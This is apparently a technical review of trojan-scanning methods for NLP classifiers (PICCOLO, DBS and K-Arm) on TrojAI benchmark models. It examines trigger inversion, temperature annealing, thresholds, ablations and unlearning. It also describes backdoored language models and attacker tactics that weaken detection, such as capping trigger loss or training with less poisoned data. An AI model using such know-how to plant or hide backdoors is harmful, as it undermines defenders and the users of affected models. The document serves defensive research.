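The first term has a weight of 1. It pushes $y_z$, the classifier's output when the unknown words are in the text, towards the target label, as in any trigger inversion.

In the second term, $r$ is the transformer's vector summary of the text, and $I_\ell$ measures how much each coordinate of $r$ matters to the classifier's choice of label $\ell$. The search should favour words that produce large values in the important coordinates. Liu and colleagues print this term with a plus sign, but minimising it would then make the product small, while they explain that the search should make it large. The sign is presumably an error, so the formula above uses a minus. PICCOLO also uses $I_\ell$ in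 its later word discriminativity analysis, which tests how sensitive the model is to the words found.

The third term penalises the total weight, with $w_3 = 0.1$ when more than two entries of the word vector are above 0.5 and $w_3 = 0$ otherwise. It is meant to leave a few clear candidates instead of many words with weights near 1. The term makes sense only because the vector can leave the simplex, where the total is always 1 and two entries can never both be above 0.5. Liu and colleagues describe the goal as a single entry above 0.5, but their formula allows two. The two descriptions agree if the count covers both unknown words.

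The optional fourth term uses the output $y'_z$ of a clean model, if the defender has one, to discourage words that also move that model away from the victim label $\ell_0$.

The search uses a learning rate of 0.5. PICCOLO runs it once with the unknown words at the beginning of the sentences and once with them at the end, to cover triggers that work in only one half of a text. The exact position mattered little. In the round 6 test, placing the words at the beginning and end gave an accuracy of 0.917 on models based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and 0.896 on models based on GPT-2. Placing them at random positions in the first and last quarters gave 0.904 on both.

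### How much each part contributes

PICCOLO found many of the triggers that the token search missed. In round 5, 357 trojaned models had triggers with at least one multi-token word. The adapted GBDA failed on 197 of these models, and PICCOLO caught 160 of those. In round 6, GBDA failed on 70 of 187 such models, and PICCOLO caught 59 of those.

PICCOLO also ranked a real trigger word in its top ten for ten of 12 trojaned DistilBERT models from the round 6 training set, while GBDA did so for one. But the two scanners differ in several ways, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement comes from searching over words.

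The ablations come closer to an answer. Liu and colleagues ran them on the test set from round 6. According to NIST's *Round 6 Test Dataset*, it consists of 480 sentiment classifiers trained on product reviews, half of them poisoned. Adding up the results for the two architectures gives:

| Version | Trojans missed, out of 240 | False alarms, out of 240 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PICCOLO | 27 | 18 | 0.907 |
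| Tokens instead of words | 46 | 41 | 0.819 |
| Gumbel-softmax instead of tanh and delayed normalisation | 66 | 42 | 0.776 |

Searching over tokens instead of whole words led to more missed trojans and more false alarms. Liu and colleagues attribute the additional missed trojans to searches that got stuck on the wrong combination of tokens, as in model #231. The additional false alarms came from strings of tokens that form no words but have a high ASR on clean models. The balance between the two kinds of error depended on the architecture. On the GPT-2 models, the token version and the full version each missed 13 trojans, but false alarms rose from 12 with the full version to 26 with the token version. The word list therefore helped on these models mainly by ruling out nonsense strings that would have caused clean models to be flagged as trojaned.

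Even without word encoding, PICCOLO was more accurate than the adapted GBDA, which reached about 0.70 on the same models. Word encoding therefore accounts for less than half of the difference in accuracy between the two scanners.

Replacing tanh and delayed normalisation worsened the results more than removing the words did. Liu and colleagues mention only the increase in missed trojans, but false alarms also more than doubled. The result is hard to interpret because the replacement introduced a softmax, added Gumbel noise and normalised the weights in every epoch, all at once. Unless the team also changed the loss, the replacement also disabled the third term, which was the only explicit pressure towards a few clear candidates. They report only one version with Gumbel-softmax, so a different temperature or learning rate might have done better.

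Results from DBS suggest that softmax itself is not the problem. DBS searches over tokens with a softmax whose temperature changes during the search, without a word list or tanh. Shen and colleagues report that it reached an accuracy of 0.954 on the round 6 test set, compared with 0.907 for PICCOLO. On the same set, they measured 0.842 for a softmax search followed by a beam search, and 0.766 for ASCC, which uses the entropy penalty described earlier.

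Comparing DBS with PICCOLO doesn't isolate the effect of using softmax instead of tanh either, because DBS inserts ten tokens where PICCOLO inserts two words, and it uses a different rule to decide whether a model is trojaned. But the softmax searches themselves differed in how well they worked, so softmax's success seems to depend on how the search gets from a mixture of tokens to a single token. At the default temperature, Shen and colleagues found extremely small losses for both a trojaned model and a clean one, so the loss could not distinguish them.

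## Lowering the temperature until one token remains

DBS moves the search from a mixture of tokens to a single token by changing the temperature $T$ in the softmax:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(w_j/T)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k/T)}$$

The Gumbel-softmax has the same temperature, but DBS adds no random noise inside the softmax, so the same scores always give the same weights. For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the results are:

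| Temperature | Weights | Change in the second weight per unit of its own score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.21 |
| 0.25 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 | 0.07 |

The last column comes from the derivative of the softmax,

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial w_k} = \frac{\alpha_j(\delta_{jk}-\alpha_k)}{T}$$

where $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j=k$ and 0 otherwise. Write $g_k = M[k]\cdot\nabla_e L$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight of token $k$. The chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to the token's score:

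$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = \frac{\alpha_k}{T}\Big(g_k - \sum_j \alpha_j g_j\Big)$$

Gradient descent raises the score of any token whose $g_k$ is below the weighted average. But the gradient is also proportional to the token's current weight, so a token with almost no weight has almost no gradient, however useful it would be. Lowering $T$ increases the factor $1/T$ but shrinks the trailing tokens' weights exponentially, so their gradients eventually shrink too. In the example, the second token's response drops from 0.21 at $T = 0.5$ to 0.07 at $T = 0.25$ and 0.003 at $T = 0.125$.

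With a real vocabulary, one token has to outweigh many more rivals. If a token's score is $d$ higher than those of BERT's 30,521 other tokens, and the others are all equal, its weight is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 30{,}521\,e^{-d/T}}$$

For a weight of 0.99, the lead $d$ has to be about $14.9T$, which is 29.8 at a temperature of 2 and 3.7 at 0.25. The change is also much more abrupt than with three tokens. With a lead of 8, the weight is 0.002 at a temperature of 2, 0.09 at 1 and 0.997 at 0.5, so halving the temperature once can turn a broad mixture into practically one token.

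### Too many mixtures or too many wrong words

At a high temperature, the weights change gradually and many tokens still have a usable gradient. But the search can then reach a low loss with a false trigger inside the convex hull, a mixture of tokens that corresponds to no word. This is why the unconstrained search, at the default temperature of 1, reached tiny losses on both a trojaned and a clean sentiment model from TrojAI's round 6. Shen and colleagues found that DBS gave clearly different losses on the same two models.

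Starting at a very low temperature causes a different problem. As $T$ approaches zero, the space of possible scores divides into regions, one for each token, where that token has the highest score. Inside a region, the inserted embedding is almost exactly that of the leading token, so the loss is nearly flat, but it changes suddenly at the borders. If the trigger is a single token and no other token works, only one of BERT's 30,522 regions has a small loss, and the gradient in the others gives little information about where it is. Shen and colleagues plotted the low-temperature loss of a real trojaned model and found many steep peaks. A search at a low temperature tends to stop at valid tokens with a low ASR.

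DBS uses the Adam optimiser, which divides each score's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so even a very small gradient can produce a step close to the full learning rate. The search may therefore keep moving at a low temperature, but in large jumps. With DBS's learning rate of 0.5, one step in a token's score can multiply its weight relative to the others by 1.3 at a temperature of 2, and by 7.4 at 0.25.

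DBS has no sampling noise, so it avoids the varying gradients that Jang and colleagues saw at low temperatures. But if the temperature falls too early, DBS can still settle on a token before it has compared enough alternatives. *HQ-VAE* (2024), a paper on training networks to represent data with discrete variables, similarly reports worse reconstructions when the temperature fell too fast.

### The DBS algorithm

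Shen and colleagues write the search as a constrained problem, in which the temperature is the quantity to minimise:

$$\min\; T \quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{inv}} < \beta'$$

The bound $\beta'$ is the highest loss at which the search may cool further. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Optimise the scores by gradient descent at the current temperature.
2. Every $s$ epochs, compare the loss with $\beta'$.
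3. If the loss is below $\beta'$, divide the temperature by 2 and continue from the same scores.
4. Otherwise, multiply the temperature by 5, up to a maximum of 2, and add Gaussian noise to every score.
5. If one token has a weight of 1 at every position and the loss is below $\beta'$, save these tokens as the best trigger so far.
6. Repeat until the epochs run out.

Halving the temperature in step 3 has the same effect on the weights as doubling every score. It shifts weight towards the tokens that already score highest, without any new evidence from the model about which token is right. The next round of optimisation provides that evidence, because the loss will rise if the wrong tokens have gained weight.

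Step 4 is the backtracking. One failed check cancels more than two successful ones, because a failure multiplies the temperature by 5 and a success only halves it. Ignoring the maximum temperature, the temperature falls in the long run only if more than about 70 per cent of the checks succeed. DBS does not save earlier scores, so backtracking raises the temperature without restoring an earlier point in the search. The new temperature may also be one that DBS has not used before. For example, 0.25 becomes 1.25, which lies between two of the earlier values.

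Shen and colleagues' prose description of the search differs slightly from their algorithm. In the prose, the search first tries random noise and raises the temperature only if that fails. The algorithm does both after every failed check, and their conference slides also combine the two into one step.

The noise is drawn from $\mathcal{N}(0,\delta)$ with $\delta=10$. By the usual convention, 10 is the variance, so a typical change in a score is about 3.2. Programs often take the standard deviation instead, which would make a typical change about 10. At a temperature of 2, raising a score by 3.2 multiplies the token's weight relative to the others by about 5, while raising it by 10 multiplies it by about 150.

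Step 5 also needs some interpretation, because a softmax weight never equals 1 exactly. A computer using 32-bit numbers would round the weight to 1 once the top token's score exceeded the others by roughly $27T$, assuming the others were equal. In practice, a program could accept a weight slightly below 1.

Shen and colleagues search for ten tokens, which requires 305,220 scores with BERT's vocabulary. They run the search for 200 epochs on 20 sentences per class, with an initial learning rate of 0.5. They do not state $s$, $\beta'$ or the starting temperature, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to look for these in their released code.

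Cooling lets one token dominate in fewer epochs. Suppose each epoch is one optimisation step and the learning rate lets a score change by about 0.5 per step. If the leading token's score rises while all the others fall, its lead grows by about 1 per epoch. Starting from equal scores, the token then needs about 30 epochs to reach a weight of 0.99 at a temperature of 2, but only four at 0.25.

Ten positions are more than most triggers need. For triggers longer than ten tokens, Shen and colleagues found that a subset of the tokens could have a high attack success rate. When the trigger is shorter, the loss may barely depend on the leftover positions, but cooling still reduces each of them to a single token. For example, a token that leads by only 0.5 over rivals that are tied with one another has a weight above 0.99 after the temperature is halved six times from 2.

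The spare positions could also hold ordinary praise or criticism, which would flip the label without a trojan. To keep the words neutral for sentiment models, the team included a randomly chosen clean TrojAI model. Models for named-entity recognition, which label the people, places and other names in a text, have many possible pairs of victim and target labels. DBS spends 20 epochs on each pair and continues with the two most promising.

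### A run with four tokens

The earlier example shows how a false trigger fails when the temperature drops. Tokens A, B, C and D have embeddings (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 3), and the label flips when both coordinates exceed 1. D is the real trigger, but a mixture of B and C also flips it. Suppose the search has reached scores of 0, 2, 1.6 and −2 for the four tokens, and the loss is below the bound whenever the label flips. This run leaves out the gradient steps between checks to isolate the effect of the temperature.

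| Check | Temperature | Weights of A, B, C and D | Embedding | Does the label flip? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.16, 0.43, 0.35, 0.06 | (1.90, 1.59) | Yes | Halve |
| 2 | 1 | 0.07, 0.55, 0.37, 0.01 | (2.22, 1.50) | Yes | Halve |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.01, 0.68, 0.31, 0.00 | (2.73, 1.23) | Yes | Halve |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.00, 0.83, 0.17, 0.00 | (3.33, 0.67) | No | Multiply by 5, add noise |
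| 5 | 1.25 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.12, 0.83 | (2.62, 2.97) | Yes | Halve |
| 6 | 0.625 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.02, 0.98 | (2.94, 3.02) | Yes | Halve |
| 7 | 0.3125 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | (3.00, 3.00) | Yes | Save D |

The first three checks succeed although D has almost no weight. By the fourth, B has replaced C, the second coordinate drops below 1 and the false trigger stops working. The noise then changes the four scores by −2, −3, −1 and +5, which happens to give D the highest score.

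In a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, noise will rarely select the right token so directly. It is more useful for disrupting the current distribution, so that gradient descent can try again at a temperature where more tokens have some weight. This may take more than one attempt. In the example that Shen and colleagues draw, the first backtrack leads to another wrong token, and the search has to return to the highest temperature before it finds the trigger.

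At the fourth check, the omitted gradient steps would raise C's score and lower B's, which could restore the false trigger even at a temperature of 0.25. Cooling therefore does not rule out a false trigger, but it makes one hard to keep. With only B and C in the mixture, the label flips as long as each has more than a quarter of the weight, so at temperature $T$ their scores have to be within $1.1T$ of each other. That allows a difference of 2.2 at a temperature of 2 but only 0.27 at 0.25. With a learning rate of 0.5, Adam can easily overshoot such a narrow range, although its steps get smaller when successive gradients point in opposite directions.

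### Is the true trigger always a global optimum?

Shen and colleagues justify their method by claiming that the true trigger is a global optimum at every temperature. On their account, a large area around the trigger has low loss when the temperature is high. This area shrinks as the temperature falls but always contains the trigger, so a search that stays inside it will end at the right token.

The words "at every temperature" add less than they seem to. Any distribution with positive weights is available at any temperature, because the scores $w_j = T\ln\alpha_j$ produce it. The false trigger with weights (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), for example, requires a lead of 0.29 for token A at a temperature of 1, and 0.07 at 0.25. The embedding is the same in both cases, and so is the loss. The lowest achievable loss therefore doesn't depend on the temperature, and if the true trigger is a global optimum at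 one temperature, it is a global optimum at all of them. (Strictly, the softmax can only approach the trigger, so the optimum is a limit.)

Lowering the temperature changes which weights a given set of scores produces. At a temperature of 0.5, the loss as a function of the scores is the same as at 1, but with all distances between score vectors halved. Adam's steps stay about the same size, so the surface becomes rougher relative to them. Shen and colleagues describe the points in their illustration as weight vectors, but the loss of a fixed weight vector cannot change with the temperature, so the illustration makes sense only if the points stand for scores.

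By the same reasoning, minimising $T$ in the constrained problem does not in itself require a single token. Any mixture with a loss below $\beta'$ satisfies the constraint at an arbitrarily low temperature if its scores shrink in proportion. DBS tends towards a single token because it halves the temperature without changing the scores, and the next few gradient steps may be too large, or too few, to restore the earlier mixture.

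The true trigger also may not be a global optimum. The attacker's training gives it a small loss but does not ensure that every other input has a larger one, so some mixtures, and even some real words, may do better. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, trained Flan-T5-small, a small language model, to classify film reviews and planted the trigger "Tell me seriously", which worked on every test review. They then ranked inputs by how strongly they moved negative reviews towards the positive label. "Seriously" came 830th out of about 30,000 tokens, behind words such as "Effective" and "empowered", and the whole trigger came 1,892nd among three-token phrases. They ranked by the difference between the label probabilities, not by DBS's loss, but both measures improve as the target label becomes more probable.

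Li and colleagues also tested DBS on topic classifiers built from a larger language model, Qwen3-4B. In 20 models trojaned with the same phrase, DBS recovered one of the 60 trigger tokens. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and their models are very different from the BERT classifiers for which Shen and colleagues designed DBS. Still, one would expect this result if many other inputs have a loss as low as the trigger's.

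The algorithm can work with the weaker assumption that the true trigger's loss is close to zero. If the loss is above $\beta'$, the search can't have found the trigger, so it makes sense to raise the temperature and try again. In most optimisation problems, nobody knows how low the best loss is, so nobody can tell from the loss in this way that a search has stopped at a poor solution.

But the bound has to allow for triggers that sometimes fail. Suppose a trigger flips 19 of 20 sentences with a loss of 0.01 each, and the classifier gives the target label a probability of 5 per cent on the last one. The average loss is then 0.16, nearly all of it from that last sentence. With a bound of 0.1, DBS would reject the true trigger and move away from it. An attacker could also raise the trigger's loss on purpose.

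A low loss is much weaker evidence than a high one, as the first three checks in the four-token run showed. If the loss stays high, the model may be clean or the search may have failed. In either case, DBS continues the search until its 200 epochs are over.

### Removing temperature scaling or backtracking

Shen and colleagues tested the two parts of their method on 20 trojaned and 20 clean models for each of three tasks. They report precision, the share of flagged models that really are trojaned, and recall, the share of trojaned models that the scanner flags. Without temperature scaling, precision was only 0.56 to 0.58. Without backtracking, recall fell to between 0.70 and 0.80. Converting their figures into numbers of models gives:

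| Version | Task | Trojans missed, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 20 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DBS | Sentiment | 1 | 0 | 0.975 |
| | Named entities | 2 | 1 | 0.925 |
| | Question answering | 3 | 0 | 0.925 |
| No temperature scaling | Sentiment | 1 | 15 | 0.600 |
| | Named entities | 2 | 13 | 0.625 |
| | Question answering | 2 | 14 | 0.600 |
| No backtracking | Sentiment | 4 | 0 | 0.900 |
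| | Named entities | 5 | 1 | 0.850 |
| | Question answering | 6 | 0 | 0.850 |

The sentiment label is an inference. In the published table, the first and third tasks are both labelled "QA", a mistake also found in the preprint by Shen and colleagues. Their other tables list sentiment, named entities and question answering in that order, so the first "QA" should almost certainly be "sentiment".

Temperature scaling makes by far the larger difference. Without it, the scanner flagged 42 of the 60 clean models, compared with one for the full method. The version without scaling missed five trojans instead of six, but only because it flagged so many models. These results agree with the loss curves for the unconstrained search.

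The test does not show that cooling is the only way to avoid these false alarms. If the scanner scored each model by the loss of a mixture, testing real tokens afterwards might have cleared many of the clean models. Shen and colleagues also do not say whether they chose a new detection threshold for each version. Doing so could have reduced the false alarms, though the scanner would then have missed more trojans.

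With backtracking, the search detected three more trojaned models on each task and raised no additional false alarms. The effect is consistent across tasks, though three models out of 20 is a small difference. Without backtracking, the search kept lowering the temperature regardless of the loss. That version presumably also lacked the random noise, because the algorithm adds noise only when it backtracks, so the improvement could come from the noise, the higher temperature or both.

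The loss curves for one trojaned question-answering model from round 8 show how backtracking can help. ASCC, the method with an entropy penalty, quickly found a false trigger, and the penalty then pushed it to single tokens with a large loss. The token-replacement method by Wallace and colleagues used real tokens throughout, but its loss fluctuated without settling at a good solution. DBS also began with false triggers, but it escaped them after backtracking and, according to Shen and colleagues, found the real one.

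A search can also recover from wrong tokens without changing the temperature. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) used a softmax relaxation to reconstruct a language model's exact input from its output probabilities. Their method, SODA, keeps the temperature at 0.05 and multiplies every score by 0.9 after each step. This has the same effect on the weights as raising the temperature by 11 per cent, so SODA backtracks slightly at every step, while DBS does so only after a failed check. SODA also clears Adam's running averages every 50 steps and restarts from random scores every 1,500 steps.

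The full method exactly recovered 79.5 per cent of random inputs of up to ten tokens. This fell to 20.0 per cent without the shrinking of the scores and to 44.2 per cent without the resets. The relaxation with none of these additions and the standard version of Adam recovered 23.4 per cent, about the same as a search over free embeddings, which recovered 24.6 per cent. On this task, optimising over token weights had no advantage over searching free embeddings until the search could also abandon wrong tokens.

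SODA tests the highest-scoring real tokens after every step and stops when their loss is practically zero. In the experiments by Skapars and colleagues, tokens that reached this loss were always the original input, because the output probabilities contained enough information to identify it. A single class label contains far less information, and many different phrases can produce it.

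## Turning a search result into a verdict

A trigger search returns its best candidate whether or not the model has a trojan. To reach a verdict, a scanner needs to cover the possible targets and positions, score what each search returns, and decide how good a score must be to count as evidence of a trojan.

To cover both universal and label-specific triggers, a scanner needs a search for each target label and another for each pair of victim and target. The team behind DBS counted the searches this way for an earlier image scanner, K-Arm, which Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*. For $N$ labels, with $N$ greater than two, the total is

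$$N + N(N-1) = N^2$$

Not knowing the trigger's position multiplies this number, and PICCOLO doubles it by searching separately at the beginning and end of the sentences. Liu and colleagues also tried random positions within the first and second halves, which lowered accuracy on round 6 DistilBERT models from 0.917 to 0.875. Accuracy on GPT-2 models stayed at 0.896 because four fewer missed trojans offset four more false alarms. DBS also tries every combination of position and target that the competition allowed, which came to nine trigger types in round 7.

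Neither scanner tries several trigger lengths, so both rely on part of a long trigger being enough to expose the trojan.

Running more searches also makes a false alarm on a clean model more likely. If each search had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, 30 independent searches would produce at least one in 26 per cent of clean models.

### Dropping label pairs early

The number of searches becomes a problem in named-entity recognition. A model with six entity types has 30 ordered pairs of victim and target, so running DBS for 200 epochs on each pair would take 6,000 epochs for every trigger position. Shen and colleagues run each pair for 20 epochs and keep only the best two. If those two get the remaining 180 epochs, the total falls to 960 per position.

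They describe this as similar to K-Arm, but K-Arm repeatedly picks one label to optimise further instead of making a single cut. After a short warm-up on every label, it favours those where the search has made good progress. The choice is partly random, so a label that starts badly can still be picked later.

The K-Arm paper also shows why it is risky to discard candidates in a single early round. In one trojaned image model with 14 labels, the true target was not among the best five after ten steps, so a scanner that kept only those five missed the trojan. Early selection averaged only 58 per cent accuracy on the training models from TrojAI's first four rounds. DBS may select more reliably because it ranks pairs by loss instead of trigger size and waits for 20 epochs. But the temperature has had little time to fall by then, and a pair could rank highly because of a mixture that no real token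 can reproduce.

### Comparing the lowest loss with a threshold

Once the searches are over, DBS takes the label with the lowest inversion loss and compares that loss with a threshold $\beta$:

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases}\text{trojaned} & \text{if } \min_y L_{\text{inv}}(\hat t_y, y) < \beta\\ \text{clean} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\hat t_y$ is the best trigger found for label $y$. This threshold is separate from $\beta'$, the bound that controls cooling during the search. Shen and colleagues also write that they call a model trojaned if any combination of settings gives a high ASR. They don't give a cut-off for a high ASR, so their released code may combine the two tests.

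They choose the threshold $\beta$ separately for each task, using a quarter of the training models. For sentiment, that is 12 of the 48 models in round 6. The defender therefore needs some models already known to be trojaned or clean, even though DBS does not train a detector on them. The accuracy reported for the training sets includes the models used to choose $\beta$, so the test-set results are the fairer measure.

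The right threshold may depend on the attack. Shen and colleagues report results with a loss threshold of $\beta = 0.3$ for two attacks and $\beta = 1$ for a third, which was designed to make the trigger harder to find. A loss of 0.3 corresponds to a typical target-label probability of $e^{-0.3} = 0.74$, and a loss of 1 to 0.37. With two labels, a probability of 0.37 is too low to flip a sentence's label, so the looser threshold could flag a model even if the search had found nothing that reliably changed its answers.

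### The two assumptions behind the threshold

The rule rests on the two assumptions introduced with trigger inversion. Write $L(y)$ for the lowest loss that the search can reach for label $y$, and $y^*$ for the true target. The first assumption, about a single trojaned model, is

$$L(y^*) \ll L(y) \quad\text{for every other label } y$$

The second, which compares a trojaned model with a clean one, is

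$$\min_y L_{\text{trojaned}}(y) \ll \min_y L_{\text{clean}}(y)$$

The first assumption can fail if ordinary words strongly favour another label. Li and colleagues trojaned a film-review classifier to answer "positive", but the word "bland" came closer to turning positive reviews negative than any single token came to turning negative reviews positive. A search for one token would therefore have identified the wrong target label. DBS could still correctly flag such a model, because its verdict depends only on the lowest loss, but the defender would then try to remove the wrong behaviour.

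The threshold depends on the second assumption. In Li and colleagues' trojaned model, the highest-scoring three-token phrase favoured the correct target label, giving it an average lead in probability of 0.999. The best three-token phrase in a clean model reached 0.997, so no threshold on such a score could reliably separate the two models. On Li and colleagues' Qwen3-4B topic classifiers, DBS flagged nine of ten clean models.

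A scanner can avoid comparing different models by relying on the first assumption instead. When a classifier has at least five labels, Li and colleagues compare the highest label score $\mu^*$ with the scores of the model's other labels. They fit a probability distribution $G$ to those other scores and calculate

$$p = 1 - G(\mu^*)^{K-1}$$

where $K$ is the number of labels. The model counts as trojaned if $p$ is below 0.05. With seven labels, a top score at the 99th percentile of the fitted distribution gives $p = 0.059$, which is not enough. The exponent allows for the fact that the largest of several scores will often be high by chance. But a sentiment classifier has only one other label to compare with, so for small numbers of labels Li and colleagues return to a fixed threshold.

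The second assumption also fails if the real trigger has a high loss. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) trained trojans with less poisoned data and a lower learning rate, stopping as soon as the trigger worked on 70 per cent of inputs. The real trigger's loss was about 5.0, compared with about 0.6 under their default training. A search that found this trigger exactly would probably still have rejected it.

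A loss of 5.0 is hard to reconcile with their success rates. In a two-label model, any sentence that the trigger flips has a loss below 0.7. If three-quarters of the sentences flip, the others would need an average loss above 17 for the overall average to reach 5.0, which means a target-label probability of less than one in ten million. The plotted loss may therefore be on a different scale from an ordinary average, but the comparison between the two kinds of training still supports their point.

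Shen and colleagues tested a more direct way to break the assumption. They replaced the attacker's loss $L$ on triggered text with $\max(L - \phi,\, 0)$, so that training stopped improving the trigger once $L$ fell to $\phi$. At $\phi = 0.5$, DBS was still 0.80 to 0.85 accurate on the three tasks, and the triggers' ASR was 0.79 to 0.85. At $\phi = 1$, the accuracy of DBS fell to between 0.55 and 0.65, but the ASR also fell, to between 0.43 and 0.53.

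They conclude that an attacker can hardly have both a high attack success rate (ASR) and a moderate loss. With two labels, though, a sentence flips once its loss falls below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the value at which both labels have a probability of one half. A trigger could therefore, in principle, flip every sentence with a loss of 0.6 on each. The experiment included no value between 0.5 and 1, and each result came from only ten trojaned and ten clean models.

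### Testing the words themselves

PICCOLO bases its verdict on real words rather than the search loss. It takes the ten most likely words from each of its two word vectors for DistilBERT models, or the top 20 for GPT models. It then inserts these words into the clean sentences, singly and in pairs, and labels the model trojaned if any word or pair has an ASR above 0.9. Ignoring word order, this gives 210 candidates for DistilBERT models and 820 for GPT models.

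With 20 sentences, a candidate must flip at least 19 to pass, because 18 gives an ASR of exactly 0.9. A trigger that works on 95 per cent of sentences would pass only about 74 per cent of the time, even if the search found it perfectly. The opposite error is also possible, because the best of several hundred candidates may do better on these sentences than on new ones.

The choice of sentences matters even more when the trigger is a grammatical structure instead of a fixed phrase. *CLIBE* (2024), a paper on detecting such triggers, reports that a typical phrase from the poisoned data would fail an attack success rate (ASR) test on most samples of clean text.

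Long triggers cause a further problem, because one or two of their words may not flip enough sentences. Model #22 from TrojAI's round 6 has the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair from it has a high ASR. The three words "discern belief commentator" together do, but "commentator" ranks 330th in the search result. Testing every set of three from the top 330 words would mean testing about 5.9 million candidates. A beam search that starts from the best single words also fails, because "discern" does not have the highest ASR by itself.

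### Word discriminativity analysis

If no word or pair passes the ASR test, PICCOLO checks whether the classifier is unusually sensitive to any of the likely trigger words. Poisoned training teaches the classifier to treat certain words as signs of the target label, and that dependence may be visible inside the model even when a word is too weak to change the output on its own.

PICCOLO first finds how the transformer represents a word's presence. It takes a set of sentences, inserts the word at random positions in half of them and records the transformer's summary vector for each sentence. It then trains a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates, to predict which sentences contain the word. The probe's weights, $\theta_w$, show which coordinates carry this information.

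Liu and colleagues tested whether such probes work in general by training one for each of 500 random words on an ordinary pre-trained BERT model. Each probe had 3,600 sentences for training and 400 for testing, and the average accuracy was above 0.9. Even a clean transformer therefore encodes which words are present, so a successful probe is not a sign of a trojan. The analysis also has to show that the classifier uses this information to choose its label.

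For this, PICCOLO uses the importance vector $I_\ell$ that also appears in its search loss. To calculate it, PICCOLO draws random summary vectors from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. For each coordinate, it holds the others fixed and tries five values across the range seen in natural sentences. It then measures how much the classifier's preference for label $\ell$ changes:

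$$I_\ell[i] = \mathbb{E}_c\Big[\max_k \delta_\ell(c_{i\to k}) - \min_k \delta_\ell(c_{i\to k})\Big]$$

Here $c$ is a random summary vector, and $c_{i\to k}$ is the same vector with coordinate $i$ set to $k$. The difference $\delta_\ell$ is the classifier's raw score for label $\ell$ minus its score for the label it originally gave to $c$. If changing one coordinate moves this difference from 0 to 5, $c$ contributes 5 to that coordinate's importance.

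The discriminativity score for word $w$ and label $\ell$ is the dot product

$$d_w^\ell = \theta_w \cdot I_\ell = \sum_i \theta_w[i]\, I_\ell[i]$$

PICCOLO flags a model as trojaned if any score exceeds 170. In model #22, the most likely word was "belief", and its score for the negative label was 193. In clean model #35, the most likely word was "ignite", and its highest score for any label was 119. PICCOLO could therefore flag model #22 from one of its seven trigger words without reconstructing the phrase.

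A weakness of the published formula is that a coordinate's importance can never be negative. It measures how much the coordinate matters, but not whether raising it favours the target label or the other one. Suppose the preference for the target is $2c_1 - 2c_2$ and both coordinates range from −1 to 1, so each has an importance of 4. A word with probe weights (1, −1) pushes the classifier strongly towards the target, yet its score is $4 - 4 = 0$. A word with weights (1, 1) has no net effect on the classifier, but scores 8. Keeping the sign of each coordinate's effect would swap the two scores. It would also be closer to Liu and colleagues' argument for their method, which compares the probe's weights with those of a linear approximation to the classifier.

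The threshold of 170 also depends on how PICCOLO trains its probes, because doubling all the probe's weights doubles the score without changing which sentences the probe classifies as containing the word. Liu and colleagues chose the threshold empirically and suggest thinking of it as the highest score any word reaches in any clean model.

Despite these problems, the analysis worked well on the competition models. The scores clearly separated 12 trojaned from 12 clean DistilBERT models in the round 6 training set. On the test set, removing the analysis lowered PICCOLO's overall accuracy from 0.907 to 0.769:

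| Version | Trojans missed, out of 240 | False alarms, out of 240 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR test and discriminativity analysis | 27 | 18 | 0.907 |
| ASR test only | 95 | 16 | 0.769 |

The analysis found 68 more trojans and added only two false alarms, so most of the false alarms came from the ASR test.

PICCOLO can reach a correct verdict without finding the attacker's words. *ParaFuzz* (2023), which used PICCOLO to help detect poisoned inputs, reports that the words PICCOLO found usually differed completely from the real triggers. PICCOLO did better on the round 6 DistilBERT models, where it usually ranked a real trigger word in its top ten.

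### Removing the trojan with the inverted trigger

If the inverted trigger activates the same behaviour as the real one, the defender can use it to remove the trojan. This is called unlearning. Shen and colleagues write the objective as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D'}\Big[L(f(x;\theta),\,y) - L(f(x\oplus\hat t;\theta),\,\hat y)\Big]$$

where $\hat t$ is the inverted trigger and $\hat y$ its target label. The first term keeps the model accurate on clean text. The second makes the target label less likely when the inverted trigger is present, but it has no lower limit, so the optimiser could keep reducing it without making the model any more useful.

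For the experiment, Shen and colleagues used the more familiar procedure of training the model on correctly labelled texts, some of which contained the inverted trigger, so that it learned to ignore the trigger. They used 10 per cent of the original training data and inserted the trigger into a fifth of these texts. This requires much more clean text than the 20 sentences per class used for scanning.

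They did this for 20 trojaned models from each of three TrojAI rounds and measured the results on the full test sets:

| Task | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.980 | 0.051 | 0.909 | 0.892 |
| Named entities | 0.957 | 0.032 | 0.978 | 0.959 |
| Question answering | 0.998 | 0.091 | 0.727 | 0.720 |

The average ASR across the tasks fell from 0.978 to 0.058. Shen and colleagues give the starting value as 0.987 in their introduction, and Reese and colleagues repeat that figure in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). Judging by the table, two digits seem to have been swapped.

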